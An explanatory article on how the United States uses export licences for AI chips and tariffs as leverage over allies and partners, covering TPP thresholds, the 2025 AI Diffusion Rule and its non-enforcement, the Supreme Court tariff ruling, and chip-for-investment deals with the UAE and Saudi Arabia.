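# US pressure on allies over access to AI chips and datacentres in the competition with China

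## AI chips, datacentres and US export controls

The United States controls who may buy the most advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run AI models. Since 2025 it has tied access to these chips to other things it wants from foreign governments: investment in the United States, better trade terms, security promises and looser ties with China. These governments include treaty allies such as Japan, South Korea and Britain, and partners without a defence treaty, such as the United Arab Emirates, India and Malaysia. The main legal instruments have been export licences, which allow foreign buyers to obtain chips, and tariffs, which are taxes on imports.

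### What an AI chip is, and who makes it

An AI chip multiplies large tables of numbers and adds up the results, hundreds of trillions of times a second. Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the market, released its H100 in 2022. The later H200 is essentially the same chip with more memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a study from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Each has one logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the die supply it with numbers fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The H100 has five stacks, and the H200 has six of a newer type.

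Leading AI models are trained on many chips at once. NVIDIA sells its H100 chip in servers of four or eight, with links that carry 900 gigabytes a second between chips, and each chip can draw up to 700 watts. An AI datacentre connects many of these servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job. A hundred thousand H100s could draw 70 megawatts before cooling, which is why countries with cheap power and spare land want to host AI datacentres. Customers can own the computing power, or compute, that a datacentre supplies, or rent it from the other side of the world.

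In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan (2025) argues that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Algorithms and know-how leak, while compute is physical and comes through a narrow, specialised supply chain. Controls still matter at the frontier because each advance takes more compute than the last, although Egan acknowledges that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. The Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched an OpenAI reasoning model a little more than four months after its release, but reproducing an advance takes less compute than making it first. Egan also cites DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that the company's problem had never been money, but the bans on advanced chips.

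Producing an H100 takes companies in several countries. Nvidia designs it in the United States. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates it on a custom process called N4, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU specs upgraded*. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A small group of American, Japanese and Dutch firms supplies the factories' machines. One of them, ASML in the Netherlands, is the only commercial seller of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

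Washington has leverage over this supply chain partly because American firms design the leading chips and partly because buyers lack another supplier. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy (2024) judged that Chinese factories produced too few good advanced chips for China's own needs and so were unlikely to export many. Winter-Levy also described this shortfall as contingent on current conditions, and it is the part of the situation most likely to change. Scarcity adds to US leverage. Older and newer AI chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity, as IFP points out, so when supply is short, a licence for one buyer means a longer wait for another.

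Other countries also control parts of the chip supply chain, so pressure on allies was implicit in US export controls from their first week. The United States acted alone when it first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*, a law-firm commentary, predicted that the long-term effect would depend greatly on whether Washington could get the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to adopt similar controls.

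### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the chip controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the bureau may regulate exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country. US jurisdiction over a chip therefore continues after its sale, so a datacentre owner in Dubai may need US permission to transfer servers to someone else in the city.

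Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. In a hypothetical case, a datacentre company in Malaysia with a parent company in Beijing orders servers containing H100s from a Taiwanese assembler.

The first test is whether the item is on BIS's control list, where entry 3A090 covers AI chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Entries ending in ".z" cover products, such as encryption equipment, that BIS lists elsewhere for other reasons but that reach the same performance. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory as entry 3A090.c, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The H100 servers in the example are clearly on the list.

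The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to chips that never pass through the United States. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a lawyers' commentary, BIS claims jurisdiction over a product made wholly abroad without American parts if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it is made on American-designed equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere use such technology, so a chip made in Taiwan falls under American law as if it had been exported from the United States. For AI chips the rule applies whatever the destination, and BIS kept that worldwide scope when it rewrote its regulations in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In December 2024, BIS went further for chipmaking tools bound for China, claiming jurisdiction over any foreign-made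 tool that contains an integrated circuit of American origin.

A licence requirement can depend on the destination. Country Group D:5 is the American list of arms-embargoed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists its members as of November 2026, including Afghanistan, Belarus, China, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China and names Macau separately each time. Exporters also need a licence for two wider groups, D:1 and D:4, which BIS drew up over other security concerns and which include the Gulf states. Malaysia was outside all of these until November 2026, when BIS added it and four other countries by name. So for most of the period, a Malaysian address could not have been the basis for a licence requirement.

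Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The rule therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. Many exporters seem to have overlooked this after May 2025, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted the world into tiers of access and had moved the headquarters test to another part of the code. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the test had applied all along and pointed companies towards voluntary disclosure of past violations, according to a lawyers' note on Mondaq.

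The scope of the test is disputed. It covers chips shipped "for an entity" headquartered in China, and in November 2026 BIS interpreted this phrase broadly, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Under BIS's interpretation, the phrase covers a Chinese company that bought the chips, even indirectly, and one that rents more than half of a datacentre's compute without owning any chips. BIS added that the phrase had always meant this. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of past deals contestable, and companies that relied on a narrower interpretation have good reason to contest it.

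If the exporter does need a licence, BIS has wide discretion over whether to grant it. BIS publishes a starting point for each kind of application, which can be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. Under its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, applications for most D:1 and D:4 destinations began with a presumption of approval and those for D:5 countries with a presumption of denial. BIS can change the starting points by issuing another rule, and in March 2024 it put some chip applications for China under case-by-case review, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V*.

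Licensing also leaves much more room for negotiation than a flat prohibition, because a government can delay a licence or attach conditions to it. In comments on the 2022 controls, one company or trade group asked BIS for statistics on applications that were still pending, had drawn a notice of intent to deny, or had been returned without action, and on licences issued with restrictive conditions. These are all ways a government can make a buyer wait or accept conditions.

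### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needs a number that separates an AI chip from the processor in a games console. Since October 2023 that number has been total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and this step makes up almost all of the work in an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by the bit length stops a designer from changing the score just by quoting a different precision. BIS adds up the scores of all the processing units on a chip and, if the chip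 works at several bit lengths, uses the highest result.

For the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a table and so doubles its headline rate. BIS counts only dense calculation, without the shortcut, so the usable figure is half, or 1,979. This already contains the factor of 2 (it equals 2 × 989.5 MacTOPS). Hence:

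TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same score, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. At 64 bits, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a score of 4,288, which BIS ignores because it is lower.

A datacentre chip falls into the top class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100 scores more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this class if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic, is at least 5.92. A chip that scores exactly 1,600 therefore qualifies if its logic occupies about 270 square millimetres or less. Without the density test, a designer could sell several small, efficient chips, each under 4,800, for the buyer to link together. IFP puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the limit, which is right for the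 1,600 threshold but too high for the 4,800 one.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the advanced chips and servers in a group, such as those in one building. The November 2026 rule on rented compute sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued the first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers, and some chipmaking equipment. BIS justified the controls on military grounds, saying China wanted the chips for AI models that would help it design weapons and run surveillance, with the larger aim of surpassing the armed forces of the United States and its allies. When companies complained that the rule had come without warning, BIS replied that a six-month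 delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones, and BIS answered that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density. The same rule extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop China from buying through third parties, and introduced the headquarters test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the full package.

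That extension matters more for allies and partners than anything in the 2022 rule. BIS adopted it to prevent diversion, the movement of chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one. As a side effect, Gulf governments that had planned large datacentres and had the money to build them now needed Washington's approval to receive American chips, which gave the US leverage in negotiations with them.

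### Tariffs, and what the Supreme Court took away

Export licences give the US leverage only over governments that want to buy the licensed goods, while tariffs give it leverage over nearly every government, because nearly all want to sell to the US. In July 2025, Egan left the question of how access to American technology might enter trade negotiations to future research. Negotiators brought it into trade talks without waiting for that research.

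The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, and Congress has delegated parts of it to the President through separate laws, each with its own conditions. In 2025 President Trump began with the least restrictive of these, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows a President who declares an emergency to "regulate" imports. No earlier President had used it for tariffs. Trump declared emergencies over illicit drugs and the trade deficit, and from April 2025 announced a tariff of at least 10 per cent on almost every trading partner, with higher "reciprocal" rates for many. The American Society of International Law gives the peak rates as 25 per cent for Canada and Mexico and 145 per cent for some Chinese goods. Such a law is useful in negotiations because it let the President announce a rate for one country and change it within days.

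On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) gives the fullest plain account. Chief Justice Roberts, for the majority, reasoned that regulating is different from taxing, and that the government could not name a federal statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. He added that "regulate" appears in the act with eight other verbs, such as "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", none of which lets a President raise revenue. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought that tariffs are an ordinary way to regulate imports, and milder than the outright bans the act allows. Within the majority, Roberts and two others also held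 that Congress must clearly grant a power of such economic weight, while Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

The ruling struck down both the drug-related tariffs and the worldwide ones. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the "reciprocal" tariffs, which many governments had spent 2025 trying to negotiate down, lost their statutory authority.

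Other tariff laws remained in force. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President tax imports of a product after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. Recent Presidents have used it on steel, aluminium and cars, and it can also cover semiconductors. The Court explicitly distinguished Section 232, whose text mentions duties and lets the President take such action as he "deems necessary". Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs in response to a particular country's unfair practices, after an investigation, and is the basis for many of the tariffs on Chinese goods. Section 122 of the same act allows a general tariff of up to 15 per cent, but only for 150 days unless Congress extends it. Washington could therefore still threaten tariffs, but it could no longer threaten to impose them overnight on whichever country and at whatever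 rate it chose. Section 232 became more important for chips because it applies to a product and does not require a dispute with the country that makes it.

The Court's ruling did not affect chip licences, because they rest on the 2018 act, but part of its reasoning is relevant to them. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any American state, and the majority declined to read the emergency law in a way that would have permitted such taxes. Washington may block a chip export, but charging a fee to allow it would invite a constitutional challenge.

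### What Washington can ask for

Before the 2025 deals, Winter-Levy sorted American opinion on AI exports into three camps. Supporters of control would limit the best chips to a small group of close allies, because a host government could steal the models in a datacentre on its soil or seize the building. Supporters of diffusion would sell widely and fast, because they fear that customers who are refused will turn to China. Saudi Arabia, short of American chips, had recently put $400 million into the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Supporters of leverage would use the chips to win concessions. The camps disagree mainly about how soon AI will become decisive and how soon China could supply the customers Washington turns away. Leverage is the hardest of the three to practise, because other countries must believe that the government is willing both to sell and to refuse. A policy of control would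 undermine the offer to sell, while diffusion would undermine the threat to refuse.

The concessions themselves are of four kinds, and they are worth keeping apart because one agreement often contains several.

Security conditions on a chip sale may require the buyer to guard the datacentre, screen its customers, report where the chips are or accept inspections. The buyer's government may also give formal assurances. These conditions reduce the chance that the chips will be diverted, and of all the terms of sale they are the closest to the stated purpose of the export controls.

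Financial demands are demands for investment in the United States, purchases of American goods, or a share of revenue. A promise to build a factory in Arizona does not keep a chip in Abu Dhabi out of Chinese hands. If Washington requires such a promise for a licence, it is charging for access, even if the licence also has security terms.

Trade terms are changes in how the partner treats American commerce, such as lower tariffs, fewer barriers for farm goods and lighter regulation of American technology companies. Tariff negotiations usually cover such terms, so the question in each case is whether chips were part of the bargain or only appeared in the same announcement.

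Political alignment means that the partner changes its own conduct towards China. It may match American export controls or sanctions through an alignment clause in a trade agreement, remove Chinese equipment from its networks, or join a US-led group such as Pax Silica, which Washington launched in December 2025 to organise supply chains for AI. Removing Chinese equipment can also be a security measure, since a datacentre without it is arguably a safer place for American chips. An alignment clause is broader than a security measure, however, because it binds the whole country, not just those who hold the chips.

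## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office, the Biden administration announced terms for selling AI chips to every country in the world. The terms are in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Export Control Reform Act allowed BIS to put the rule into effect without prior public consultation, but companies had until 15 May to comply. According to The Washington Times (2025), Biden's team wanted to make the next administration work from its plan. The Trump administration declined, and two days before the deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule is still worth studying because it set in advance, with specific numbers, how many chips friendly countries could have and what they could do to get more.

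### Three groups of countries

Earlier licence requirements covered only certain destinations and Chinese-owned buyers. The Diffusion Rule required a licence to send the top class of chips to any buyer in any country, but exempted most sales to close allies. BIS justified the worldwide requirement by pointing to Chinese companies that had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. If every sale needed permission, BIS could see where chips were going and attach conditions to the riskier sales.

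The exemption covered 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied interests. A company based in one of these places could buy any number of chips without a licence if its ultimate parent was also based in the group. It had to certify that it would not, without BIS's permission, pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

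BIS kept its presumption of denial for China, the rest of Country Group D:5 and Macau. Every other country fell into a middle group, which included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India, Israel, Malaysia and the Gulf states. Lawyers soon called the groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, as in the law firm Perkins Coie's guide, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

BIS also put export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A company would need a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Perkins Coie estimated was about double the largest training run at the time. BIS would, by default, deny licences for recipients from outside the favoured group. A thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once, so BIS treated even one leak as irreversible. Together, the two controls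 would keep the largest training clusters, and the models trained on them, in the United States and a small circle of allies.

### Limits for the middle group

BIS wrote the limits in TPP. Dividing them by 15,832, the score of one H100, converts them into H100 equivalents.

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | each buyer, each calendar year |
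| Ordinary licences | 790 million | about 49,900 | the whole country, 2025 to 2027 |
| Ordinary licences, after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | up to about 99,800 | the whole country, 2025 to 2027 |
| Approved national operator | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to about 320,000 | each company in each country |
| Approved universal operator | no fixed figure | 7 per cent of the company's own total | each company in each country |

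BIS would presume approval of ordinary licence applications until a country reached its limit, then refuse the rest. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, and neither did chips that later broke down or left the country. Because the limit measured computing power, a country could buy only half as many chips if each was twice as powerful as an H100.

Small orders did not count towards the national limit if the buyer ordered directly from the exporter rather than through a distributor. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the exemption was too generous, because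 research and small businesses rarely need 1,700 chips a year and someone with several shell companies could claim the allowance several times. BIS had partly guarded against this by treating companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer, so anyone attempting it would have to hide who owned the shells. Carnegie proposed a threshold of about 300 H100s, doubling each year for three years.

### Approved datacentre operators

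A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user", an operator vetted in advance by BIS that can import chips without a licence for each shipment. This status had two versions, depending on where the company was based.

Companies from the United States and the 18 favoured countries could apply for universal status, a single approval for datacentres anywhere outside the barred countries. In return, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and the favoured countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. These limits left at most 25 per cent of a company's computing power for the whole middle group. Three countries at the 7 per cent ceiling would use 21 of those 25 points, so middle-group governments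 would have been competing with each other for the same American datacentres.

National status was open to companies from any country that was not barred, and covered one country at a time. Its limit rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set the schedule to lag about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. An operator of either kind also needed permission to train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in a middle-group country, but could run finished models for customers there.

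Many of the conditions concerned physical and computer security. Operators had to meet the US government's high-security standard for cloud services and undergo an outside audit every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. Nobody who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces could enter unescorted. Every six months, operators had to account to BIS for the chips at each site, and their records had to be open to inspection. National operators also had to list their customers and explain how they would prove the chips were still in the country, for instance by measuring how long a signal takes to reach a nearby server.

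Other conditions concerned the operator's ties to China. The operator had to show that it no longer depended on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese companies, or on equipment that the American telecoms regulator lists as a security risk. It had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies and almost any Chinese holding of its shares or debt. It also had to follow the American outbound investment rules, which restrict investment in sensitive Chinese technology, as if it were an American company. This last condition also applied to parent companies, so a state fund that owned a datacentre operator might have had to give up investments in China that had nothing to do with the datacentre.

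### Poland as an example

If Poland, a NATO member in the middle group, signed no agreement with Washington, Polish buyers could import about 49,900 H100s under ordinary licences by the end of 2027. Each university or company could also import 1,700 a year without a licence, so twenty buyers using their full allowance would bring in 102,000 over three years, about twice the national limit on licensed imports. The American cloud company with a million H100s could also install 70,000 of its own in Poland, more than all Polish buyers together could import under licence.

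The Polish government could raise the national limit to about 99,800 by formally assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. BIS described these assurances as security commitments. The White House described them more broadly, as arrangements to align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

Signing an arrangement with Washington might also have decided whether Poland could have national operators. BIS is inconsistent on this point. In one passage it says that Washington may seek government assurances before approving a national operator, but in another it makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. If the second passage applied, a government that signed would gain far more than 50,000 chips, because each approved company could have up to 320,000 by 2027. However, Poland could not negotiate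 its way into the favoured group. Carnegie points out that the rule did not mention promotion from one group to another.

### Leverage, and what Washington wanted for it

Before January 2025, Poland needed no American licence for AI chips. The rule would have required one, then offered to relax the requirement in return for commitments. The Gulf states had needed licences since 2023, so the rule would have changed less for them, and it would have helped in one respect by letting them know how many chips to expect. Washington would also have kept some leverage after the chips were delivered, because if either government withdrew from an arrangement, BIS could cancel the approval of national operators in that country and stop universal operators from working there.

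Carnegie describes the rule as a compromise between control, promotion of American exports, and leverage over "geopolitical swing states". The rule used that leverage mainly for security. BIS asked for guarded buildings, vetted staff, records of where the chips were and distance from Chinese suppliers. Clean energy is the only item on the White House's list that is hard to describe as a security measure. BIS did not ask host governments for investment in the United States, purchases of American goods or lower tariffs. The requirement that American companies keep half their computing power at home favoured the American economy, but it bound the companies and affected host governments only indirectly.

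### Objections and replies

The rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle group, including Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece and the Baltic states. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected in a joint statement the same day. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that letting it buy chips without limits was in America's own interest. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, complained that the rule treated EU members and NATO allies unequally. Fourteen of the 17 belong to NATO, while Ireland, which does not, was in the favoured group, so BIS had not sorted countries by NATO membership.

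Members of the European Parliament said the division threatened the EU's single market, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The certification would have required a German company that bought chips under the exemption to ask Washington before passing them to a Polish company, or renting them to one for training a very large model, although EU law treats the two as part of the same market. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that officials and researchers also feared the limits would derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) expected no noticeable effect on Poland in the short term, but possible damage later to its ability to develop advanced models.

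India and Israel also complained about being left out of the favoured group. Carnegie thought the European, Israeli and Indian complaints had merit. It suggested moving Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU into the favoured group. It also suggested giving India a higher limit, because 50,000 chips would cover most commercial use in most countries but India would soon need more.

Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", Defense One (2025) reported, and the Semiconductor Industry Association also objected. Chipmakers argued that countries facing limits would turn to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on America for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, however,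 according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, a lawyers' commentary.

The administration defended the rule mainly as urgent. A senior White House official told reporters that American models were between six and 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, so "every minute counts". Officials also pointed to the exemption for small orders. This was a fair reply to universities but a weak one to Nvidia, because a few large buyers can take most of the chips even when most orders are small. The defenders' case that the rule would not drive customers to China was stronger for the near term than for later years. China then had few good chips to export, but a country that felt shut out in 2025 would have good reason to turn to another supplier as soon as one appeared.

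### The decision not to enforce

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status". Allies had made the second complaint themselves, and the European Commission welcomed the decision. The older controls on China and on the countries added in 2023 remained.

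A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement. It concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so BIS had to submit it to Congress, which it had not done. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the government had five years to pursue violations. According to WilmerHale, another law firm, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, as part of its rule on rented computing power.

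Non-enforcement also weakened the headquarters test for Chinese-owned companies abroad. The Diffusion Rule required a licence for the most powerful chips everywhere, so BIS had narrowed the older provision containing that test to less powerful chips. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could read the remaining text as allowing the sale of H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) called this a partial suspension of controls on sales to Chinese firms. BIS took a year to issue guidance that the text did not allow such sales.

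Carnegie had set out the options a few days before the decision. It preferred a simpler set of tiers with more countries in the favoured group. Washington could instead keep nearly all advanced chips in the United States, but American companies needed the electricity available in countries such as Canada and Norway, and Japan and the Netherlands might relax their controls on chipmaking tools in response. Repeal without a replacement would please industry, but it would leave smuggling through Southeast Asia unsolved and give up leverage over the Gulf.

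The remaining choice was to bargain with each country separately and ask for whatever Washington wanted, including trade concessions. Carnegie supported some of this, particularly pressing the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chips, but doubted that the government had enough staff to negotiate dozens of such deals. The Biden administration had taken months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and had failed to reach a wider one with the United Arab Emirates. Carnegie also warned that negotiators might trade away a strategic technology for something as minor as larger purchases of American soybeans. The Trump administration chose to bargain. The President was touring the Middle East when BIS made its announcement, and the first large deals followed there.

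## Chips for investment in the Gulf

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for the largest group of AI datacentres outside the United States. Earlier on the same tour, in Riyadh, Trump had announced Saudi commitments that included large purchases of American chips. Neither country has a defence treaty with the United States. Both had needed licences for AI chips since 2023, and the Biden administration had been slow to grant them. Trump offered far more chips and wanted in return investment in the United States and promises to keep the chips out of Chinese hands.

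### The bargain with the UAE

The Abu Dhabi campus is to cover ten square miles and have five gigawatts of capacity, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 is building it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of the UAE's president. The first part, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI.

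The official announcements did not specify the number of chips. Malay Mail (2025) carried a Reuters report that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest for their own datacentres in the UAE. Fortune (2025) reported that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. That is three to five times the 320,000 that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved national operator by 2027.

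In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, without breaking the sum down into projects. The May agreement tied some of this money to datacentres. The UAE undertook to invest in, build or finance American datacentres at least as large and powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). By October the obligation was to match the value of the chips with investment, dollar for dollar. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), a Bloomberg report, states that BIS licensed several billion dollars' worth of chips after the UAE made concrete plans for a certain amount of investment in the United States, and that the timing of the next licences depended partly on the UAE's next plans. Matching datacentres would cost more than matching chips, because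 a datacentre's owner also pays for land, power and cooling.

The security terms came after the chip numbers. In May the US and the UAE agreed on a framework under which the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, prevent chips from being diverted and check who was using the datacentres. They left the detailed requirements to a working group. Some American officials thought the agreement was too vague for a country with close business ties to Beijing, and that Washington had got too little in return for raising its offer from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000.

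G42 had already promised to unwind its ties with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, as part of its Biden-era partnership with Microsoft. The May framework reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would run the datacentres. This gave American companies most of the business and put them in a position to block Chinese customers from using the chips.

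*US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (Khaleej Times, 2025) reports that G42 runs its own chips under a BIS-approved compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment. In February 2026 the company said it intended to add cryptographic chip tracking and user verification. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told Congress this would let American officials see whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters. Helberg also called it a voluntary pilot, and by then G42 had held a licence for three months.

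### Licences and deliveries in the UAE

American companies received licences before G42 did. In September 2025 BIS allowed Microsoft to ship GB300s, among Nvidia's newest chips, to the UAE with the combined computing power of 60,400 A100s, a much older model. The number of GB300s is far smaller, since each is as powerful as many A100s. Microsoft says it already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under earlier licences.

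On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with both companies. For G42, this was about a third of one year's share under the draft agreement. G42's Talal Al Kaissi said in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) that the campus would need "a lot more". A recent Saudi plan allows 14 megawatts for 6,000 chips of the same generation. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 80 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of the planned campus's power capacity.

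The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on 8 May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived in the UAE, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He did not say how many chips had arrived or who had bought them. He presumably meant the first batch under G42's licence, since Microsoft had been running Nvidia chips in the country for some time.

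### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The Saudi sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs, in the week of Trump's visit. The reports of dollar-for-dollar matching concern the UAE, although Humain is also developing datacentres in the United States with an American partner.

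Humain's targets have changed several times. In May 2025 Nvidia planned to supply it with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. In November Humain raised the figure to as many as 600,000 over three years, according to Zawya's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*. Amazon would install up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, and Elon Musk's xAI would anchor a datacentre of more than 500 megawatts. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* puts Humain's expected need at 400,000 chips over four years. Washington licensed 35,000 chips, about 6 per cent of the largest target.

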